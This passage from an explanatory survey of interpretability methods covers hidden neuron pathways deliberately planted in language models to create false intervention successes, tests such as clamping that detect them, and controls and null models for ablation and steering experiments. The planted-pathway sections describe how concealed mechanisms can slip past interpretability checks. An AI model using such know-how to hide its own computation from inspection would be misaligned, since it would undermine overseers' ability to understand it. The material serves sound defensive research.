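- **Hijacked:** units that drive one existing neuron.
- **Distributed:** units that drive 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range:** units that drive 128 existing neurons but never push any of them outside its natural range, so that only the combination of values is unusual.

They then perturbed the residual stream at an earlier layer with whole-state patches, differences of averages and several versions of DAS, for about 1.4 million interventions in total. They ran each intervention once with the planted pathways on and once with them off. An intervention was a false success if it produced the predicted answer only with the pathways on.

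They scored each candidate test by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen false success above a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect test scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the test tends to rank genuine successes as more suspicious. The table gives the lowest and highest average scores across the four models and two tasks.

| Test | Silent, hijacked and distributed pathways | In-range pathways |
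|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural state | 0.21 to 0.62 | 0.20 to 0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28 to 0.82 | 0.30 to 0.68 |
| Adding the unnatural part to other states | 0.57 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.59 |
| Clamping later neurons | 0.82 to 1.00 | 0.39 to 0.94 |
| Projecting later activity, then clamping | 0.82 to 0.99 | 0.48 to 0.90 |

Distance to the nearest natural state scored worse than guessing on the pronoun task in every model (0.21 to 0.46). False successes were often closer to natural states than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push is enough to activate a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the ordinary mechanism often takes a larger one.

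Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much natural states vary in each direction, did better in some models and worse in others. The third test, from Grant and colleagues, isolates the part of a patched state that doesn't fit the pattern of nearby natural states, adds that part to other natural states and checks whether the output changes.

These results matter because researchers already use closeness to natural states to defend their interventions. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags patched states whose Mahalanobis distance is above 2. It classes a flagged state as pernicious if the patch produces at least a tenth of the difference between the two original runs. But a genuinely successful patch also has a large effect, so effect size can't distinguish it from a pernicious one. The threshold of 2 is also questionable, because an ordinary state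 with 100 dimensions typically has a Mahalanobis distance of about 10. Unless the software rescales the distance, it would flag almost every state.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) defends its interventions in Gemma 3 by reporting that the perturbed states had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the clean ones and lengths within 10 percent of theirs. It also reports that interventions at other token positions moved the state about as far but didn't have the same effect. This is good evidence against general disruption, but it doesn't rule out a hidden pathway, which could also respond at only one position.

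### The clamping test

Liu and Chen got better results by looking at what happens after the perturbation. They first record the range of every later feed-forward neuron in ordinary runs that end in the same answer. They then repeat the perturbed run while forcing each of these neurons to stay within its range, and measure how much of the answer's lead disappears:

score = lead lost through clamping / typical lead in ordinary runs

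For example, suppose a patch makes the logit for "she" 4 higher than the logit for "he", clamping reduces this lead to 1, and the typical lead in ordinary runs is 3. The score is the reduction divided by the typical lead, or 3/3 = 1. If the perturbation changed only things that don't affect later layers, clamping would not change the lead and the score would be 0.

The high scores for the first three kinds of pathway partly follow from how the researchers built them. A silent unit's natural range is only 0, so clamping switches it off, which is nearly what the researchers did to identify false successes. They therefore treat these pathways as a basic check and the in-range pathways as the real test. Clamping scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on the in-range pathways in the three larger models, because no single neuron takes an unusual value.

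A stricter version compares the neurons' joint activity with ordinary runs. Before clamping, it replaces each later layer's activity with the closest match to the pattern in 30 similar ordinary runs. This raised the scores for in-range pathways to 0.73–0.85 in the Pythia models and on the agreement task in Qwen2.5-7B. On the pronoun task, it scored only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B, where no test was reliably better than guessing.

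Individual scores are also less stable than they appear from the averages. Repeating one GPT-2 setup on different hardware lowered the clamping test's score from 0.86 to 0.76 and the score of the test from Grant and colleagues from 0.72 to 0.51. The number of false successes fell from 246 to 66, partly because DAS found different directions.

### Searches that find the shortcut

DAS is particularly prone to false successes because it searches for any direction that produces the predicted answer. Liu and Chen trained it on models that already contained silent, hijacked or distributed pathways. On the pronoun task, planted pathways supplied most of the answer's lead in 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes, depending on the model and the kind of pathway. In GPT-2, DAS succeeded on about 90 percent of examples, which researchers would normally take as strong support for the hypothesis.

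The share was only 6 to 25 percent for in-range pathways. On subject-verb agreement, it ranged from under 1 percent in one GPT-2 setup to 76 percent in one Qwen2.5-7B setup. DAS appears to use whichever pathway is easier. The planted pathways were deliberately easy to use, since a push of one standard deviation past the threshold changed the logit difference by about 3. The 81 to 100 percent figure therefore describes how DAS behaves when an easy pathway exists, and doesn't measure how often trained models contain one.

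Another test barred DAS from the 32 directions along which the states vary most and from the direction it had found in the unmodified model. Without access to the main genuine signal, DAS still succeeded on 8 to 26 percent of pronoun examples with the same three kinds of pathway. Between 76 and 100 percent of these successes relied mostly on planted pathways. A search that succeeds in an unexpected part of the state may therefore have found a shortcut rather than a second copy of the information.

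In GPT-2, penalizing unusual activity in later layers largely stopped unrestricted DAS from relying on planted pathways. On the pronoun task, the share of successes that relied on them fell from at least 98.5 percent to less than 5 percent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent. With the penalty, the restricted search succeeded less often, but at least 92 percent of its remaining successes still relied on planted pathways.

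### Do unmodified models have hidden pathways?

Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to the same models without planted pathways, adding the Mary-and-John task for three of them. They counted the successes that scored above 1, meaning that unusual neuron activity supplied more than a typical lead. For whole-state patches, differences of averages and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8 percent of successes scored above 1 in any model and task, and usually none did.

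Even restricted searches found little sign of hidden pathways in the GPT-2 and Pythia models. When DAS had to avoid only the direction of greatest variation and the direction it had found before, it succeeded on 24 to 33 percent of examples in Pythia 6.9B, depending on the task. None of those 2,232 successes scored above 1. The genuine signal probably extends over more directions than the researchers excluded, which supports Wu and colleagues' view that success in an unexpected subspace needn't be spurious.

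Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With the same restriction, 49 of its 154 successes on agreement and 10 of its 71 on pronouns scored above 1. All 59 came from interventions at the last token in layer 20, where whole-state patches produced no such cases. The perturbation had driven normally active neurons outside their usual range, as the hijacked and distributed pathways do.

These are only candidates, because nobody knows the correct classification in an unmodified model. Clamping can also trigger self-repair in later layers, so the lost lead is an inexact measure of how much the answer depended on the unusual activity.

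The low figures elsewhere don't rule out hidden pathways either. With planted pathways, a score above 1 flagged 80 to 94 percent of false successes from silent, hijacked and distributed pathways, but at most 2.6 percent from in-range pathways, which work through unusual combinations of ordinary values. If trained models contain hidden pathways of this last kind, the check would miss nearly all of them.

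### Checking a successful intervention

For a direction inside a feed-forward block, the easiest checks are to patch the whole block and to patch the direction without its unread part. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream instead, since everything earlier layers have computed at a given position passes through it. This avoids unread directions inside a block, but not hidden pathways in later layers. Liu and Chen made all their interventions in the residual stream and still activated the planted units.

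The clamping test needs only the model and a set of ordinary prompts. A high score is a good reason to inspect an intervention before drawing conclusions from it. If the score is low, the answer probably does not depend on individual feed-forward neurons being outside their natural range at the last token. Projecting the later activity first can reveal some unusual combinations. A researcher can find out how many by planting in-range pathways in the model under study and counting the false successes that the test catches.

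The clamping test doesn't cover pathways that run through attention heads or other token positions. It also requires a fixed set of possible answers, because it compares the perturbed run with ordinary runs that gave the same answer. For a steered essay or conversation, there may be no such runs. Changes that appear only in other contexts are even harder to rule out. Grant and colleagues recommend repeating an intervention in varied contexts, but no experiment can cover every context.

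## Control perturbations and null models

Researchers can learn little about the part an intervention targets, even if it avoids every hidden pathway, because an arbitrary change of the same size might have altered the output just as much. Comparing the perturbed run with the clean run shows that the perturbation had an effect. To test whether its content mattered, researchers need a matched control, which is a perturbation of equal size without that content.

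### What each control rules out

The simplest control for an injection is a random vector of the same length, added at the same layer and positions. Suppose injecting an anger vector raises the share of angry answers by 30 percentage points, while none of 50 random vectors raises it by more than 2. Then general disturbance can't explain the effect. But random vectors are often too weak a control, because a model's states vary far more along some directions than others, and a vector drawn without regard to this usually has little overlap with the directions along which they vary most.

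A model's state might have 1,000 coordinates, of which the first 10 have a variance of 100 across ordinary texts and the other 990 a variance of 1. A completely random direction has on average 1 percent of its squared length in the first 10 coordinates, while a direction drawn with the same variances as the states has about half (1,000 out of 1,990). If later layers respond strongly to those 10 coordinates, a concept direction could easily have a larger effect than a completely random one without representing its concept. Comparing it with random directions that have the statistics of real activations rules out this explanation. Lee and Heimersheim's corrected baseline for sensitive directions was of this kind.

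When researchers ablate a set of heads, they can compare the effect with that of ablating random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers. This tests whether losing any heads at that depth would hurt the task as much. A layer with 12 heads has 220 possible sets of three, so researchers can test them all and see where the chosen set ranks. However, ablating the same number of heads doesn't always change the model's activations by the same amount.

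Shuffling the labels tests the procedure that produced a direction. The researcher keeps the same texts, assigns the labels "angry" and "calm" at random, recomputes the difference of averages and injects it at the original length. If the new direction steers almost as well as the original, the effect came from something other than the labels. The new direction tends to point where the model's real states vary most, because it is a difference between averages of those states.

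The most thorough control repeats the whole analysis on a network of the same design with random weights. A finding that also appears there comes from the architecture, the input or the method of analysis, not from training. This control is too easy to pass for a plain ablation, because an untrained network can't do the task even before the ablation. It is much more useful for methods that search for or fit an explanation, such as probes and DAS.

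### Matching an ablation for size

In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) built a control that exactly matches the size of the ablation. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which read image patches in sequence and update a running state. The smallest version has six blocks of each type and classifies 82.19 percent of 50,000 test images correctly.

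Mean ablation of a block with output x and average output x̄ amounts to adding Δ = x̄ − x to the residual stream. The control adds the same numbers in a different order:

ablation: x + Δ

control: x + ΠΔ

where Π shuffles the coordinates. If x = (3, 1, 0) and x̄ = (1, 1, 2), then Δ = (−2, 0, 2). One shuffle gives (0, 2, −2), which has the same length, 2.83. The content effect is the accuracy under the control minus the accuracy under the ablation, so it is positive when the ablation does more harm.

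Without the control, the attention blocks looked more important than the Mamba blocks. Ablating an attention block lowered accuracy by 0.49 percentage points on average, compared with 0.18 for a Mamba block. Ablating attention block L2B4 did the most damage, lowering accuracy by 1.13 points, but shuffled changes to the same block lowered it by 1.29 points on average over ten shuffles. Across the 12 blocks, the damage from ablation and the damage from the control had a rank correlation of 0.83. The average content effect was −0.016 points (90 percent interval −0.044 to 0.016), well within the margin of 0.10 that Kousar and Zia chose before the main runs. Only one block's ablation did significantly more harm than its control, by 0.19 points.

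L2B4 may still compute something useful, even though the control does as much damage as the ablation. The control keeps the block's output and adds a disturbance to it, whereas the ablation removes the output. Equal damage means that removing the output is no worse than an equally large disturbance at the same point. A ranking of blocks by ablation damage then mostly reflects how sensitive the network is to disturbance at each block.

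To check that the control did not always match the ablation, Kousar and Zia also tested two image classifiers without Mamba blocks. Ablation did up to 4.2 points more harm than the control in DeiT-Small and up to 1.0 point more in Swin-T. These results differ from those for MambaVision partly because single blocks matter little in that model. The average ablation did 0.34 points of harm in MambaVision, compared with 2.10 in DeiT-Small and 1.66 in Swin-T. Relative to the harm from ablation, content effects were about as large in MambaVision (0.20) as in Swin-T (0.24), and much larger in DeiT-Small (0.91).

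Ablating all the blocks of one type together gave a different picture. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Blocks | Sum of six single ablations | Joint ablation | Control with separate shuffles | Control with shared shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 2.96 | 20.58 | 4.22 | 7.81 |
| Mamba | 1.06 | 3.90 | 1.27 | 1.80 |

Aligned changes to different blocks add up in the residual stream, but shuffling each block separately destroys this alignment. Using the same shuffle for every block in a stage preserves it. Ablating the attention blocks still reduced performance by 12.8 points more than this harder control. The blocks therefore carry content that the network needs, although that content is largely redundant between them. The experiment doesn't establish that attention matters more than Mamba, because the attention blocks always come last within a stage.

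Shuffling can also make the control too harsh, since it may move large values into coordinates that are normally small. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the shuffled change lowered performance by 10.1 points and the real ablation by 1.4. Kousar and Zia therefore repeated the test on MambaVision by flipping the signs of randomly chosen coordinates, which preserves their magnitudes, and again found an average content effect close to zero (−0.005). The measured content effect also depends on the number of shuffles. For the first block of Swin-T, it was 1.65 points with one shuffle and 0.32 with ten.

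### The dead salmon and the random network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in the brain where activity significantly predicted the emotional situations. The analysis was wrong because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If 1,000 independent places contain only noise, about 50 will pass a threshold of p < 0.05.

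*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem and that it is harder to fix there. Other researchers had already used probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and heat maps of important pixels to find plausible explanations in untrained networks. The paper adds a small demonstration using BERT, the text model from the pruning experiments, with random weights. Some components of its activity on 300 sentences from film reviews correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests would remove the correlations but not the probe's success.

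The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on B null models, such as copies of the network with random weights, and compute

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

If 4 of 99 null models score at least as high as the real one, p = (1 + 4)/100 = 0.05. The added 1 counts the real model as one of the 100. If the real model were no different from the null models, it would be equally likely to take any rank, so it would have a 5 percent chance of ranking in the top five. Because the real model is always counted, p can never be 0. Its minimum is 0.01 with 99 null models and about 0.048 with 20.

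Comparing the trained BERT with 100 random copies, used as null models, changed the interpretation of several probe results. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but at no layer significantly better than probes on the random copies. Probes for parts of speech outperformed those on the random copies only in the middle layers. The comparison measures what training added, so the other layers may still contain part-of-speech information. A word's identity already reveals much about its part of speech, and that identity survives a pass through random layers.

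Another null model keeps the trained starting vectors of Pythia 160M and randomises only its layers. A probe on the starting vectors alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in the coordinates of named places. With random layers, this fell to about 38 percent by the end of the network, while the trained layers ended significantly higher. So the trained layers had learned something about geography beyond what the starting vectors held.

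Artefacts can remain even when the null models have fully random weights, although *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says they cannot. At a threshold of 0.05, each test has a 5 percent chance of a false finding when there is no real effect. Someone who tested 12 such layers separately would have a 46 percent chance of at least one false finding, if the tests were independent. Dividing the threshold by 12 would keep that chance to at most 5 percent, but getting a p-value that low would take at least 239 null models.

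An explanation can also beat every null model without being the only one that fits. In an example from the same paper, two internal values copy the same input of 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either value is 1. A circuit containing only one of them reproduces every output, but intervening on the other shows that the circuit is incomplete. When the input is 0, setting the omitted value to 1 makes the network output 1, while the circuit still predicts 0.

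### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

DAS looks for a variable by learning a rotation, which limits the ways in which the variable can be stored. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that limit, when the alignment map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network, so that every patch produces the answer the algorithm predicts. The proof has five assumptions:

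- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different states, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some state that produces it.
- The network is large enough to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Because each state identifies its input, the map can act as a lookup table. For each pair of input and donor, it can send the patched state to one that produces the required answer, even if the network computes nothing like the algorithm's variable.

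In practice the fifth assumption proved unnecessary. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on a version of the Mary-and-John task, using an algorithm whose one variable recorded the order of the names. Flexible maps achieved perfect or nearly perfect patching accuracy even in models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map fitted the model almost perfectly from the start of training. With rotations, accuracy rose roughly as the model's own performance improved.

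Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare the theorem to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that under a loose enough definition almost any physical system implements any computation. They accept that a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the map gives control over its output. But a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs or after further training, and a lookup table can't. They argue that explanation therefore needs tighter limits on the map, and that these limits may differ between systems. One candidate is to require a linear map, because later layers can easily read information stored linearly.

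One experiment by Sutter and colleagues fits this reply. The flexible map's accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences, because it had learned particular names rather than a general way of finding their order.

Restricting the map to linear functions helps but doesn't guarantee that the model follows the rule the map finds. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried to find a rule in Pythia 1B that no competent model follows: masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". They allowed a rotation followed by a linear map of two coordinates. Patching then shifted the model strongly towards the verb form that the rule required. The map had linked a direction that separates men from women to an unrelated one that controls whether the verb is singular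 or plural. Unlike a hidden pathway, the verb direction can be active on ordinary inputs. Rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect.

The same kind of map seemed to locate a two-dimensional subspace in Llama 3.1 8B that records a more plausible variable, whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers. Removing this subspace left accuracy at 98.8 percent, compared with 99.1 percent in the clean model and an average of 99.12 percent after removing random subspaces of the same size. Patching the subspace can change the answer, but addition hardly depends on it, unless self-repair made up for its removal. An absurd rule is also a useful control, because if a type of map fits the absurd rule as well as the serious hypothesis, the fit is not evidence for the hypothesis.

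### When the metric or the comparison prompt reverses the result

An attention head can look helpful or harmful depending on how researchers alter the prompt. In GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer helps with the Mary-and-John task by signalling that a name has occurred before. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the repeated name and then restored this head's clean output, the probability of the right answer fell, which made the head look harmful. When they swapped names instead, the harmful effect disappeared. They suspect that noise creates off-distribution states, which would disturb the earliest heads most.

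The comparison prompt also affected where GPT-2 XL seemed to recall facts. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the subject with noise, restoring feed-forward outputs around layer 16 recovered much more of the answer than restoring them elsewhere. When they instead replaced the subject with another, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, this peak almost vanished. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored at once.

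In Kousar and Zia's recent study of MambaVision, ablation lowered accuracy significantly more than the control in only one block. In that block, however, the control lowered the log probability of the right class more, by 0.066 nats. Kousar and Zia also compared the right class's rank among all 1,000 classes, which doesn't change if every logit is multiplied by the same factor. The ablation and the control worsened the rank about equally. The difference in log probability therefore mostly reflected a change in the model's confidence, not in its ordering of the classes.

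The data used to compute the averages for a mean ablation can matter just as much. Kousar and Zia measured an average content effect of 0.23 points on images 384 pixels wide when they used average outputs from images of that size. With average outputs from 224-pixel images, they measured −0.005 points and would have missed the effect.

### Judged text and selected examples

Language models that judge open-ended answers make errors, so a score measured under injection can't be interpreted without the score from a clean run. Suppose a judge detects a concept in 90 percent of the texts that contain it and wrongly reports it in 10 percent of those that don't. If an injection puts the concept into 20 percent of answers, the judge will report it in 26 percent (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 80). If the answers from a clean run, without the injection, never mention the concept, the judge will still report it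 in 10 percent of them.

The error rate may also rise when a perturbation damages the text, because a judge can mistake vague or repetitive writing for the concept. Answers produced under random directions are a useful control for this if they are about as incoherent as the steered ones. The judge should see all the answers in random order without knowing which run produced them, and people should check a sample, as Bhalla and colleagues did for coherence.

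Striking examples are weaker evidence than they seem. If a random direction produces an apt-looking answer 2 percent of the time, a researcher who reads 200 answers will find about four on average and has a 98 percent chance of finding at least one. An example can show what an effect looks like, but readers also need to know how many answers the researcher generated and how they chose the example. Choosing the best layer and strength creates the same problem on a larger scale, so the control directions should go through the same search, which the random directions in Zou and colleagues' ten-word task did not.

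Labels that researchers invent after reading the output need particular caution. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that many plausible stories can explain the same behaviour after the fact, and that language models' explanations of themselves often don't reflect their actual computation. It is safer to write down the label first and then have the judge test it on new prompts.

### What to state so that others can check a result

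Most controls are cheap. A shuffled ablation takes one further run per shuffle, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that randomising part of a trained network requires no retraining. Together with the checklist from Kousar and Zia, its recommendations suggest that a report on a perturbation should give, besides the exact operation:

- the behaviour under study, the prompts, and the data behind any average or donor value
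- the size of the change relative to the residual stream, for both the perturbation and its controls
- how the researchers drew each control, how many they drew, and what it preserves
- the effects of the perturbation and the controls separately, with intervals, on more than one metric
- how many heads, layers, strengths and directions the researchers tried, and which data they used to choose among them
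- for judged text, the judge's instructions, its agreement with people and a random sample of answers
- for a claim of no effect, the largest effect that would count as negligible, fixed before the main runs
- the models and kinds of prompt to which the claim applies, and the rival explanations that remain.
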